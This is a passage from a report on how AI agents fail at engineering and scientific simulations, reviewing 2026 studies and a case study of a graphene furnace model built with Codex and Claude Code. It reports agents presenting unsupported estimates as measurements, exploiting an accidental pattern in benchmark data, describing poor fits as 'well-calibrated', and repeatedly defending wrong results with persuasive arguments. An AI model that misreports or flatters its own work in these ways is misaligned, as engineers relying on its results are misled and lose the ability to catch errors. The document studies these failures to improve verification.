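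Documentation did not eliminate silent failures either. On one task, most runs left out one option, and the resulting curve was wrong by a factor of about 100,000. On another, the agent correctly calculated a quantity at each scale but then averaged the values into one number, although the task required the whole curve. The documentation did not cover the units or the final processing step for these quantities.

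The other four tasks used real observations and required the agent to plan a longer analysis. In one, it had to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the universe's expansion rate from the brightness of exploding stars. It got the dark energy share almost exactly right in every completed run. But these data cannot determine the expansion rate without the stars' true brightness. The agent's estimate of the rate only reflected the range of values it had allowed at the start, yet it reported the estimate as a measurement. Rawat and Flek say the agent added the expansion rate without permission, but the prompt they print asks for it. The agent's fault was not warning the user that the request could not be met.

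An agent that reported a single carbon fraction for the groundwater site, with a narrow error bar, would be making the same mistake.

In another task, the agent estimated the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy from how fast the galaxy rotates. Its five estimates differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, and none was close to the published value. In one run the agent mentioned a sign of trouble in its plots, but it never added a caveat to its answer. A user who ran the analysis twice would probably have noticed the disagreement. Repeating the run would not have helped in the expansion rate task, because the problem was in the data.

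### Failures that stop the run

Some failures are easy to see. Zhang, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *VFEAgent*, built a system that reads an engineering drawing and writes a script for Abaqus, a commercial finite element program. They also classified the failures of general-purpose models at writing such scripts:

- In 45% of failures, the script described the whole model but never told Abaqus to run it.
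- In 30%, it used commands that Abaqus does not have.
- In 25%, it tried to delete a protected part of the Abaqus workspace, which crashed the program.

All of these failures leave the user with no results to build on. But Zhang and colleagues drew the classification from error logs, which do not record silent failures, so it does not show how often a script ran and gave a wrong stress.

VFEAgent scored 100% on a measure that counted a job as successful if it finished and produced a readable results file. This measure can miss modeling errors, because a beam with the wrong kind of support can still produce a readable file. In a separate test of how well it read drawings, VFEAgent scored only 0.60 out of 1 for detecting how the structure was supported.

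*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as complete if it produced at least one image. On 50 simple structural and thermal tasks, completion rose from 69% to 93% when the model could read the error log and rewrite its script. People who inspected the images also gave these runs higher marks, 3.59 out of 4 against 2.74. A set of fixed repair rules raised completion to 77%, but the improvement in the human marks was small enough to be due to chance. Error messages can help an agent get a script running, but they can't help it correct a mistake that produces no message.

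### Tests on measured data

Measured data are messier than the inputs of a benchmark function and often lack an exact answer to check the agent's work against. Researchers therefore usually withhold some of the measurements and test whether the agent's model predicts them.

**Machine sensors.** *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) presents NextUnit-Bench, the largest such test in 2026. It uses 24 public datasets, a few of them simulated, on equipment such as bearings, batteries, wind turbines and oil wells. An agent gets data from some machines and has two hours to build a program that detects faults, estimates wear or predicts remaining life. The researchers then run the program on data the agent was not given, usually from different machines.

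The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, removed 43% of the error left by a simple baseline, while standard automated modelling tools removed less than 20%. Astra also read and programmed 20 published methods, and only 6 of the 30 resulting programs beat its own design for the same data. Even so, 8.6% of Astra's programs did worse than the baseline, as did 20.7% of GPT-6 Luna's. Two runs of the same agent could differ by more than 30 points on a single dataset, so one good result is weak evidence that the next will be good.

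The people who collected the air-conditioning data had introduced faults into every unit on the same schedule, so the time of a reading was enough to predict a fault. Most of the leading agents found and used this pattern. Testing on hidden units could not expose the problem, because those units followed the same schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

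The agents could not have discovered that the pattern was an accident by analyzing the same readings further. That required someone who knew how the faults got into the data. A reviewer could also overlook the problem, because building engineers often have good reasons to include the hour of the day in their models.

Tests designed by people, like those designed by agents, can overstate a model's accuracy. Several published methods for diagnosing bearing faults report over 99% accuracy. Astra programmed three of them, and they reached 58% to 67% when the researchers tested them on bearings left out of the training data. The comparison is not exact because the researchers could not get the original split of the data.

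The same study suggests that a reviewer should look at an agent's method. The researchers had each agent's method written up as a plan of about 500 words, with no code, and gave it to another agent to carry out. When Astra followed Luna's plans, it wrote all the code itself, but its score fell from 44.2 points to 31.5, about the same as Luna's when working alone. Most of the difference between the two agents lay in choices that fit in a one-page plan, which an engineer can read far more easily than the program.

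**River flows.** Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HydroAgent*, had nine agents calibrate a flood model that the US National Weather Service uses for flash-flood forecasts. The score for how well each simulation matched the measured flows was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − simulated)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

A perfect match scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average flow every time scores 0. An experienced hydrologist using a statistical search program set the reference at 0.85. At the river gauge described in most detail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.754 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.749, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored below zero. The abstract gives these figures as averages over four gauges, but the results section reports them for only one. Opus 4.7 was the only model to reach the reference, and it did so at one gauge.

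Li and colleagues describe three recurring faults. Some agents stopped after one or two of the 20 rounds allowed. Weaker agents kept proposing values outside the physical range, such as a negative share of paved ground. Even the strongest sometimes diagnosed the error correctly and then adjusted the wrong input. For example, they might see that the river fell too fast after a flood and change the speed of flow in the channel instead of the storage in the soil.

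The study also includes a sample of the written diagnosis that agents could request during calibration. It describes a simulation with an NSE of 0.22 as "well-calibrated" and a timing error of 32 hours as minimal. The rating scale the researchers use classes an NSE of 0.50 or below as unsatisfactory, and 32 hours is a long time in a flash flood. An engineer who read only the words would be misled.

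These agents were current in April 2026, and newer ones may do better. The score measures fit to the same record the agent was tuning against, so a good score would not show that the model can predict the next flood. Showing that would require validation on a separate period.

*PowerBench* (2026) tests agents on questions about power system equipment. The agents did reasonably well with one device but struggled to compare several, and many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed. The data are synthetic, however, and the evidence on geotechnical work is even more limited. *GeoMCP* (2026) cites an evaluation in which language models without guidance solved fewer than 30% of geotechnical problems, but that evaluation used set problems and did not test agents on borehole records.

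### Complete specifications and known answers

In most of these tests, the task description already includes choices that an engineer would normally have to make. In one of Hamdi and colleagues' structural dynamics tasks, it specifies the mesh, the clamped points, the force, the material properties, the time step and even the default damping, so the agent only has to turn them into code. In an office, much of the work is deciding what those inputs should be, as it was for the organic carbon in the groundwater job.

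Even tests modelled closely on professional work tend to supply the assumptions. Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) wrote 243 tasks based on the work of electricity market analysts for *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* One task is to calculate the battery price that would earn a 13% return over 15 years. The question includes the battery's efficiency, its wear cost, its charging limits and which years of prices to use. A client would be more likely to ask whether the battery is a good investment and leave those assumptions to the analyst.

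Open-ended questions seem to be harder for models than multiple-choice ones. Akinpelu and colleagues cite a benchmark from the Electric Power Research Institute in which leading models answered about 83% to 86% of multiple-choice questions correctly but scored roughly 27 percentage points lower on open-ended technical questions. Guessing accounts for some of that difference, because models can get some multiple-choice questions right by luck.

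An agent also needs to recognise when it should not calculate yet. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in some of its 150 structural engineering scenarios, where the agent passes only if it asks for clarification or recovers from a problem, and holds off running the analysis when that is the safe course. This matters because an agent can follow a prompt exactly and still produce a meaningless number, as happened in the supernova task.

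Researchers could count the 249 wrong programs only because they had correct ones for comparison. On a real job, an engineer would have received those programs with passing tests and no sign of error. The reference programs also allow only verification, not validation, so an agent could pass all 17 finite element tasks and still apply the wrong load when modeling a real bracket.

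## Tests of automated checks on an agent's work

Most jobs have no correct program to compare with an agent's, but software can still test the work in other ways. Four studies from 2026 did this for simulations of atoms, factories, underground gas storage and building structures. Their automated checks caught many errors that broke a rule of the software or a law of physics. In most of the errors they missed, the agent had built a consistent model of the wrong thing.

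### Five checks and what they can detect

When an agent simulates injecting carbon dioxide into deep rock for permanent storage, software can check the work in five ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much information about the job each one needs.

| Check | Error it can detect | Error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator accepts the input | A misspelled setting | A setting that refers to a rock layer missing from the model |
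| The run completes | A missing rock layer | Rock with a porosity of 180% |
| Conserved quantities balance and values are physically possible | More gas in the rock than the well injected | The wrong injection rate |
| The result matches a known solution | Time steps too long for an accurate answer | A correct solver applied to the wrong problem |
| The model matches the request | The wrong injection rate | A mistake in the request itself |

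All five checks are forms of verification, not validation, which would require measurements from the real site. The link checkers described earlier resemble the first check in the table because they confirm that an address opens but not that the page supports the claim.

### Accepted inputs and completed runs

In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) tested scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. Eight language models each wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks, 240 in all. Software put each script into a standard form, checked its grammar and ran it for ten time steps. Experts then judged whether the scripts from the five older models were scientifically correct, and a program scored those from the three newest.

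The hardest task was to simulate one block of niobium hitting another at 2 km/s. Of the 80 scripts for this task, 48 passed the grammar check, 13 ran, and one was right. Two of the 13 ran only after the researchers had switched off the forces between atoms.

The researchers also packaged the automated stages as a tool that an agent could use while writing. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each attempted the three tasks once using it, and five of the six scripts were correct. In the sixth, Sonnet multiplied the dimensions by the spacing between atoms one extra time, which made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in each direction, or about 36 times too large in volume. The script passed every automated stage because its syntax was correct and the short run finished. An expert found the error, which would show up in a picture of the system or in its thermodynamic output.

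Six runs are too few to show how much the tool helped. The agents' first drafts already passed the automated stages with few errors, so some of the improvement may have come from the agents' extra reasoning or from the tool's guide to common mistakes.

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, examined which errors go undetected when a check only confirms that a simulation model builds and runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 built simulation models of production lines from short written descriptions, using the researchers' own simulator. An automated gate built each simulation model and ran it briefly to see whether it stalled. Separately, the researchers compared each one's behaviour with that of a reference model they had written. Of 243 attempts, 207 matched the reference, 6 ran out of their token allowance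 and 30 were silent failures, none of which the gate stopped.

To find out why, the researchers put 45 defects into correct models. The gate rejected only four, all of them missing connections that stopped the production line. Defects such as a wrong capacity or time unit passed because the line still ran.

### Physical laws and other general rules

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. One confirms that parts do not appear or vanish. Another uses Little's law, which holds for any stable queue:

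L = λ × W

where L is the average number of parts in the system, λ the rate at which they arrive and W the average time each one spends there. If 20 parts an hour arrive and each stays half an hour, the system should hold ten on average.

The eight checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent failures. They also flagged 21 of the 207 valid models, mostly because the test run was too short for Little's law to hold in a large queue. The researchers wrote the checks after seeing how the agents failed, so these results probably overstate how well the checks would find new errors. Of the 45 planted defects, the checks caught 11 and the comparison with a reference model caught 32.

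Fifteen of the 16 failures flagged by the eight checks were the same mistake. The task included a break for an operator who ran two machines. The agents stopped the machines for the break but left the operator assigned to a half-finished part, so the simulator counted the break as work. The operator appeared busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. One check looks for anyone working at a stopped machine, and it found all 15 cases without a false alarm.

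None of the checks caught a mistake about demand. The agents received a model of a production line and were told that demand had doubled. The model already included the increase, but in all nine attempts the agent doubled demand again, to four times its original level.

A program can check for the operator error without knowing anything about this particular factory, because the error breaks a rule that applies in any factory. A line with 40 parts an hour breaks no such rule, since parts still balance and Little's law still holds. To find the demand error, a checker must know the demand before it doubled or ask the client whether the model already includes the increase. The wording was ambiguous enough to mislead a person too. The agents had no one to answer questions, so the study does not show whether they would have asked.

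A simulation can likewise conserve mass while answering the wrong question. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, built a system for simulating carbon dioxide storage that uses all five kinds of check. They describe four recurring failures when language models write or revise simulation inputs:

- The model writes something the simulator cannot accept, such as obsolete syntax.
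- It combines valid parts into a setup that is physically inconsistent or differs from the request.
- It corrects one error and breaks something that worked. During development, a model rewrote a whole input file to remove some warnings and deleted the event that drove the solver, so the simulation never took a step.
- Its errors go unnoticed because the simulation finishes.

Their solution limits the language model to interpreting the request and writing any parts that the system has no rule for. Ordinary code calculates values such as the starting pressure at each depth, assembles the input and runs the checks.

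The team tested this on two flow problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6, making 20 attempts under each of four setups. When the model worked unaided, 5 of its 20 inputs had a valid structure and no simulation passed all the checks. Documentation and worked examples made all 20 inputs valid, but still no simulation passed. Adding code to repair the structure of the files did not help. All 20 simulations passed once code also calculated the starting conditions and well controls. But the team had used both problems while developing the code, so this result does not show how the system would perform on a new one.

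During development, one request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide a second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. The agent's inputs used 5 or 10 kg a second and did not stop on time. The mass check confirmed that

increase in stored gas = injection rate × injection time

but it took the rate and time from the simulation. The request works out at about 252 million kg. Injecting 10 kg a second for all 3,650 days would store about 3.15 billion kg, over 12 times as much, and the two sides of the equation would still agree. The team responded by having code build the injection schedule and by adding checks that compare the rate, timing and stored mass with the request. Five further runs all passed.

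Taverniers and colleagues also planted seven defects in a valid input and turned off the checks that normally precede a run. Four defects stopped the simulator, one failed the physics checks, and two passed. One of these two was a negative density for solid rock, which got through because the density check covered only the fluid. The other gave the caprock, the layer that holds the gas in, the same permeability as the storage rock. The caprock was then no longer a seal, but the results barely changed over the simulated period. The full system rejects a negative rock density before the run. To catch the caprock error, it would have to compare each layer's permeability with the request.

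### Known solutions

Comparing a result with a known answer can expose errors that break no physical law. Taverniers and colleagues made the first time step of a simulation 1,000 times longer and switched off a feature that keeps the solver stable. The run passed the physics checks, but its results differed from the original run's by up to 8.6%, compared with the team's limit of 1%. In *OceanCoder* (2026), a simulation of lowering a load to the seabed ran successfully, but the time of first contact was off by 0.93 seconds, far more than the tolerance of 0.01 seconds.

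Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, describe a system with three layers of verification. The first layer tests the system's calculation engine on ten standard beams, trusses and frames before an agent designs anything. The error must stay below 1% where a formula gives the exact answer, and below 2% or 3% where the answer comes from a separate commercial program. All ten cases passed, which shows that the engine calculates correctly but not that an agent will describe the right structure to it.

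The known answer used to check an agent's work may itself be wrong. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira asked Opus 5.5 to rebuild a published model of a workshop that welds parts of offshore wind turbine foundations. Three versions that the agent wrote in Python gave 5.11 to 5.14 working days per foundation, but the published model gave 4.84. The researchers traced the gap to an error in the published model, which reserved the wrong crane while workers fitted parts together. Once corrected, the published model gave 4.98 days. The agent then built nine more models from the corrected description, and all came within 0.4% of that figure.

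Before the correction, the agent had also built six models in the researchers' simulator. The models whose results were closest to the faulty published value came from runs in which the agent had simplified some of the rules. An engineer who tested the models against that value would have preferred the less faithful ones.

Each Python version cost about $2 and took 14 minutes, so building a model several times is affordable. Repeating the build helps only when the versions do not share a mistake. All nine attempts at the demand task made the same mistake of doubling demand again. Similarly, an agent's tests can repeat a misreading in its code.

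### Comparing the model with the request

The second layer in Luo and colleagues' system is meant to catch misread requests. Software checks that the structure has supports and that the loads are in place. The system then draws the structure with its dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for the user to confirm the drawing before calculating anything.

Suppose a client wants a beam over two spans of 12 metres each, but the agent reads 12 metres as the total length and designs for two 6-metre spans. Under the same load per metre, the same beam over the real spans would bend 16 times as far, because deflection grows with the fourth power of the span. The permitted deflection, 1/300 of the span, would only double, so a beam at half its limit in the calculation would be at four times its limit in the building. The automated checks could all pass because they would use the 6-metre spans too,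 but a user who looked at the drawing could notice the wrong span.

The third layer compares the results with limits on deflection and strength. If a design fails, the language model receives a list of the violations and their sizes and revises the design, up to ten times. The team ran 44 cases ten times each with DeepSeek V4. With this feedback, 98.6% of designs met the limits, compared with 56.8% without it. Adding more agents without the feedback made no difference. About six of the 440 runs with feedback still ended outside the limits. All involved frames whose layout needed changes the system could not make, and each came with an explicit warning.

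The 98.6% figure uses the same limits that guided the revisions, so it doesn't measure how often the agent designed the wrong structure. Because the test confirmed every drawing automatically, the study also doesn't show how often a person would notice a misread span. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent that inspects images of its own model and consults the engineer when it is uncertain or a decision is important, but an agent that confidently misreads a request may not ask.

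Software can do more of this comparison when someone writes the request in a precise form. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for MOOSE, a finite element program whose input files list the terms of the equations separately. The verifier reconstructs the equations from the file and compares them with the intended ones, without running the simulation or consulting a language model. On 220 problems, between 41% and 60% of the runnable inputs from three language models differed from an expert's version. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the figure was 68%.

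The team tested the verifier by rewriting correct inputs. It accepted all 962 rewrites that left the physics unchanged. It accepted none of the 1,313 that changed the physics, flagging 1,286 and marking the other 27 as unresolved. This is the best result for any automated check described here, but it depends on how MOOSE lays out its inputs and on having a correct specification for comparison.

### What automation can take over

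There are strong reasons to automate these checks. Luo and colleagues' system took about two minutes per design in tests through its web page, and the computing cost less than one US cent. Software can also make comparisons that few people would have the patience for. After repairing one input, Taverniers and colleagues' system confirmed that pressure, stress and displacement matched the original run in all 495 comparisons. A check based on fixed rules also gives the same result for the same file every time.

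People also make mistakes that software is good at finding. Pernas-Álvarez built two of the factory models by hand, and in both he entered an average time in the field for a rate. Once someone has written a check for such a mistake, it can run on every later job. A firm can also make the check a stage gate, a point where work stops until it meets a criterion fixed in advance.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that a language model can write a test of whether energy is conserved, but deciding which tests suit a simulation still takes an expert. Park and colleagues had a language model mark scripts against questions such as whether the time step was 1 femtosecond. This check works only if the person who wrote the questions knew that 1 femtosecond was right.

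Someone also has to check that the inputs match what the user meant. Taverniers and colleagues tested a language model on this task, using 12 inputs that each contradicted the request and 12 valid ones. It found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one valid input and sent the other 11 for human review. It would have saved almost no work, and the team left it out of the main system.

Song and colleagues found a similar limit when they used their verifier's reports to help models correct their own inputs. When the specification came from the model's reading of the request, the reports helped some models and hurt others, because a model with a wrong specification changed correct code to match it. With an expert's specification, the reports worked better than self-verification for all four models tested.

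In the groundwater job, the engineer could write down the boundary conditions, the location of the leak and the organic carbon fraction before the agent starts. Software could then compare every input file with that list. It would detect if the agent changed the carbon fraction, but not if the engineer had written down the wrong value.

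## A reactor model built with two AI assistants

In June 2026, Chiang and He published a case study of a researcher who used two AI assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to simulate a furnace that grows graphene. The researcher was new to this kind of modelling. The study records how each error in the simulation began, how long it lasted and how the assistants replied when the researcher questioned their results.

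Chiang and He name two kinds of error that are hard to see in a simulation's output. In a false summit, the simulation converges and its results look physical, but it solves the wrong physics. In silent drift, an unchecked value or assumption passes from an early stage of the work into later ones.

### Six stages and three ways of prompting

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A furnace grows it by passing a gas containing methane and hydrogen over copper foil at 1273 K (1,000 °C) and 800 mTorr, about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The methane breaks down on the hot copper and leaves its carbon behind. A model of the furnace has to combine heat, gas flow, the movement of methane through the gas, and the chemistry on the copper.

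The researcher built the model in MOOSE, the program that Song and colleagues used in their tests. In MOOSE, a ready-made piece of code called a kernel supplies each term of the equations.

Chiang and He compared three ways of prompting. The first used a single prompt to ask for the complete model. Every file that either assistant produced this way failed to converge, and the error messages did not show a newcomer what to fix. In the second, the researcher built the model in six stages without using published papers. The third used the same stages but added constraints from the literature to the prompts. In both staged methods, the researcher ran the assistant's file at each stage and asked for corrections until the result met a criterion that required more than convergence. Using both methods with both assistants made four runs, which took 71 documented prompts in total.

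The table gives the criteria that Chiang and He recommend at the end of the study. The Stage 3 criterion used during the study was weaker.

| Stage | What it adds | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat conduction | Temperatures along the centre line fit the values set at both ends, and the heated zone reaches its target |
| 2 | Movement of methane | With reactions switched off, methane stays uniform |
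| 3 | Gas flow | The inlet speed agrees with a separate calculation |
| 4 | Flow and heat together | The flow equations let density vary fully with temperature |
| 5 | Methane in the hot, moving gas | Mass balances to within 1% |
| 6 | Surface reactions and graphene growth | Mass balances to within 0.3%, and the copper fills at roughly the rate a separate estimate predicts |

### Methane that disappeared without reacting

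Both assistants reached the first false summit in the runs without literature. The simulation showed less methane near the copper than elsewhere, as expected if the copper consumes methane, but much of that difference came from a density missing from one equation.

Let Y be the mass fraction of methane (its share of the gas's mass), ρ the density of the gas and u its velocity. The gas carries methane at a rate of ρuY through each unit of area. The symbol ∇· stands for divergence, which measures how much more leaves a small region than enters it. In a steady flow with no reactions, and leaving diffusion aside, the same amount of methane leaves as enters:

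∇·(ρuY) = 0

The product rule splits the left side in two:

∇·(ρuY) = ρu·∇Y + Y∇·(ρu)

The gas as a whole also conserves mass, so ∇·(ρu) = 0 and the last term vanishes. This leaves u·∇Y = 0, so the mass fraction does not change along the flow. If methane makes up 0.25% of the gas at the inlet, it makes up 0.25% everywhere.

Both assistants chose a kernel that computes ∇·(uY), without the density. This expands to

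∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y∇·u

and setting it to zero gives

u·∇Y = −Y∇·u

The right side is zero if the density is constant, as it nearly is for water in a pipe. A gas expands when heated. At nearly constant pressure its density is inversely proportional to its temperature T, so conservation of mass gives

∇·u = −(u·∇ρ)/ρ = (u·∇T)/T

The divergence of the gas velocity, ∇·u, is positive wherever the gas warms as it moves. There, the wrong equation removes methane at a rate proportional to the amount present, as a simple chemical reaction would. Where the gas cools, the equation creates methane. Chiang and He estimate ∇·u at about 100 per second in the heated zone.

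In a straight tube with no diffusion or reaction, the correct equation keeps Y constant, while the wrong one keeps uY constant. Heating the gas from 300 K to 1273 K makes it move 4.2 times as fast, so the wrong equation cuts the methane fraction to 24% of its inlet value.

The error took two forms in the reactor model, and both looked like real chemistry. With the wrong flow term in place, the methane fraction dipped only slightly, from 0.002500 to 0.002483, but the dip was centred on the copper. Another version largely removed the effect of the flow to suppress this dip, and methane then fell to about 27% of its inlet value over much of the reactor. Diffusion only evens out differences in concentration, so something else in that version must still have been removing methane. The study's appendix attributes this larger loss to the wrong flow term, while the main text links it to the attempted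 repair.

The kernel is easy to misuse. Its source code, MOOSE's *INSFVScalarFieldAdvection.C*, multiplies the velocity by whatever variable the user supplies. This is correct for a concentration (the mass of methane per cubic metre, ρY), which already includes the density, but wrong for a mass fraction in a gas of varying density. The documentation page, MOOSE's *INSFVScalarFieldAdvection* (2022), includes test files that use the kernel in a fluid of varying density under the comment "Scalar concentration equation". An assistant that had learned from such files could easily have reused the kernel for a mass fraction, though the study does not establish that this happened.

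Both assistants tried to pass the density to the kernel, which has no setting for it. One of Claude's workarounds combined values at cell centres with flows across cell faces, and the mismatch caused a 4.4% error in the mass balance. Solving for ρY fixed the problem. With reactions switched off, the methane fractions at the inlet and outlet then differed by less than 0.01%.

Chiang and He recommend this comparison as a test because a correct model with no reactions cannot lose methane. But comparing only the two ends may miss the error. The furnace is cool at both ends, and in the simple tube above, the wrong equation would restore the lost methane as the gas cooled on its way out. Checking for variation anywhere in the tube is safer.

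The verifier that Song and colleagues built could also catch this error if it had the right equation to compare against, but the researcher did not yet know that the equation needed a density.

### An inlet speed four times too high

The clearest case of silent drift came from Codex's run without literature. In Stage 3, Codex set the speed of the gas entering the tube to 14.6 m/s instead of the correct 3.45 m/s.

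An engineer can work this out by hand. The flow rate was 100.5 sccm, or standard cubic centimetres per minute, a unit that counts gas by the volume it would fill under standard conditions. In NIST's *Pressure and Gas Flow Unit Conversions* (2009), a reference page from the US standards institute, these conditions are 0 °C and 101,325 Pa, which equals 760 Torr. The flow is therefore 1.675 standard cubic centimetres per second. At 0.8 Torr and 300 K, the same gas takes up far more room:

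1.675 × (760 / 0.8) × (300 / 273) ≈ 1,750 cm³ per second

A tube 2.54 cm across has a cross-sectional area of π × 1.27² ≈ 5.07 cm². Dividing the flow by this area gives a velocity of 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s. NIST warns that "sccm" sometimes assumes a different standard temperature. If it were 20 °C, the velocity would be 3.2 m/s, so this ambiguity could not explain a fourfold error.

The same calculation at 1273 K, the temperature of the heated zone, gives 14.6 m/s. Codex may therefore have used the furnace temperature for gas that enters at room temperature. If so, 14.6 m/s was a realistic speed for the hot part of an empty tube, and the only error was where Codex applied it.

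The error passed the Stage 3 check because the researcher looked at the shape of the flow rather than its speed. In slow, smooth flow through a tube, the gas moves fastest in the middle and is still at the walls. This profile, divided by the average speed, is the same at 3.45 m/s as at 14.6 m/s. The wrong value then carried through Stages 4 and 5 and was discovered in Stage 6, 13 prompts after it first appeared.

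The researcher did catch a different mistake by looking at the shape of the flow. Codex had left the copper out of the geometry in one run, so the simulation did not show the two fast streams that should form as gas flows past the copper. Codex also swapped the furnace's two axes in Stage 1 of the run without literature, and the researcher had to rebuild the geometry in Stage 6.

### How Claude defended the wrong chemistry

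The second false summit arose in Stage 6 of Claude's run with literature, after the model had the right equation for carrying methane. Stage 6 calculates how quickly graphene covers the copper. If θ is the covered share, the basic equation is

dθ/dt = R_dep(1 − θ) − R_etch θ

where R_dep is the rate at which methane deposits carbon on bare copper and R_etch the rate at which hydrogen strips it off again. The factor (1 − θ) makes growth slow down as bare copper runs out. Coverage levels off at R_dep / (R_dep + R_etch), which is 0.95 in the corrected model.

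Claude produced three faulty revisions of this part of the model:

1. The first left out both the (1 − θ) factor and the etching by hydrogen.
2. The second placed the reaction on an internal boundary where it had no effect, used a fixed methane value instead of the local one, and entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012.
3. The third had an inverted formula for density. Coverage reached 0.985 in half a second, about 200 times faster than expected.

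Claude justified all three with the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas brings in fresh material. When the number is far below one, the gas replaces methane much faster than the surface consumes it. When the researcher asked about the half-second coverage, Claude defended it with this argument. Prompted a second time, Claude gave a more detailed version, and the third time it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion.

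The argument was probably true of the reactor, since the methane fraction also barely varies in the corrected model, from 0.0024748 to 0.0024750. But nearly uniform methane is consistent with both the correct model and the faulty ones, so it could not show which was right. The argument also did not address the researcher's question, which was how long the copper should take to fill.

The third revision also converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance held almost to the limit of computer arithmetic. But mass can balance even when the reaction rate is wrong, as it did in Taverniers and colleagues' simulations when the injection rate was wrong.

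An independent estimate of how long graphene should take to cover the copper shows the problem. Chiang and He divided the carbon in a complete layer of graphene by the deposition rate and got around 100 seconds. A manual audit of the equations, units and connections between parts of the model then revealed the separate faults.

The study's figures for this time do not quite agree. It also gives a combined rate of 5.74 × 10⁻⁴ per second for the corrected model, which implies about 1,740 seconds. Half a second is far too short by either figure, so the test still works, but anyone using the model to decide how long to run the furnace would need to find out which figure is right.

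Codex defended wrong results too. In its run without literature, the methane fraction was the same at the outlet as at the inlet, and Codex attributed this to a low Damköhler number. The actual cause was a faulty density formula, which had reduced deposition almost to zero. The researcher found the fault by making the copper artificially thick in a diagnostic run. In the run with literature, Codex gave the same explanation for a difference in methane flow of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is small enough to be rounding error. The cause was a unit error combined with another faulty density formula.

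Agents often approve their own faulty work, as they did with the 249 incorrect programs in Hamdi and colleagues' tests. In the reactor study, asking again made matters worse because each reply gave the researcher a more persuasive argument for accepting the error. Chiang and He advise against accepting any explanation from the assistant when coverage grows more than ten times too fast. Someone should audit the equations and parameters instead.

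### What the literature changed

For the runs with literature, the researcher picked out published constraints and wrote them into the prompts as instructions, such as "species transport must use ∇·(ρuY)". The assistants followed instructions more closely than the same facts given as background. For example, Claude noted in its literature summary that hydrogen etches graphene, but no instruction required the model to include etching, and Claude's first surface model left it out.

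| | Codex without literature | Codex with literature | Claude without literature | Claude with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Prompts in Stage 6 | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Files that converged on first run | about 52% | 100% | about 85% | 100% |
| Major corrections by the researcher | 12 | 4–5 | 12 | 5–6 |

The number of prompts in Stage 6 fell by 91% for Codex and 64% for Claude. Debugging took up about half of Codex's Stage 6 effort without literature and about 15% with it, while the share spent formulating equations rose from about 20% to 35%. This shift matters for newcomers, who can follow a written equation more easily than they can judge whether a proposed fix is physically sound.

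Some of the savings may have come from the researcher's own learning. One person carried out all the runs, and the instructions addressed the mistakes that slowed the runs without literature. If those runs came first, the researcher already knew what to look for. The prompt counts also include only requests that generated a file. Total conversational turns with Claude rose from 35 without literature to between 40 and 45 with it, because the researcher and Claude spent longer checking.

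Every file in the two runs with literature converged the first time, yet both runs included wrong results that the assistant defended. Claude also left the density out of the diffusion term in Stage 5, despite an instruction that methane transport must conserve mass. The instructions did not prevent unit errors either.

The constraints also left room for different models. Codex wrote the deposition rate in terms of methane pressure, and Claude wrote it in terms of concentration. Chiang and He call the two forms physically equivalent once the constants are converted, but the activation energy, which sets how strongly the rate depends on temperature, was 68.7 kJ/mol in Codex's model and 154 kJ/mol in Claude's. Cooling the furnace by 50 K would therefore lower the rate constant by about 23% in Codex's model and 45% in Claude's. Both models balanced mass almost perfectly, so that check gave no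 reason to prefer either one, but measuring growth at two temperatures could provide one.

### Stage gates and advice for each assistant

Chiang and He turn these lessons into a workflow for newcomers. Before opening an AI tool, the user writes down the geometry, the governing equations, the conditions at every boundary, and the operating conditions with their units. The user then adds one kind of physics at a time. For each stage, the user finds two to four constraints in published work, writes them as instructions, and sets a numerical criterion before the stage begins.

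Before moving to the next stage, the user must confirm independently that the result meets the current stage's criterion, by calculating key values by hand, comparing each term of the equations with a published source and reading the software's documentation. An assurance from the assistant that the picture looks right does not count. After the last stage, the user refines the mesh, varies the time step, and raises and lowers the reaction constants by a factor of ten to see how much the answer depends on them. Finally, the user archives the input files from every stage, the prompts, the origin of each parameter and a log of failures.

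The researcher had worked with stages and criteria throughout the study, but they did not catch the wrong inlet speed because a gate stops only the errors that its criterion covers. Chiang and He derived the stricter gates from failures they had already found, so the study cannot show how well those gates would work on another model. The principle still applies to other models. In the groundwater job, for example, the engineer could catch a false loss of solvent by switching off chemical decay and requiring that all the leaked solvent is either still in the model or has flowed out of it.

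Chiang and He also give separate advice for each assistant. Codex worked quickly and accepted approximations without warning about their limits, so they advise users to do a rough calculation to check every number it supplies. Claude did more checking before it ran anything but argued more elaborately for incomplete equations, so they advise users to compare its equations term by term with published sources and never to ask Claude whether the equations are complete.

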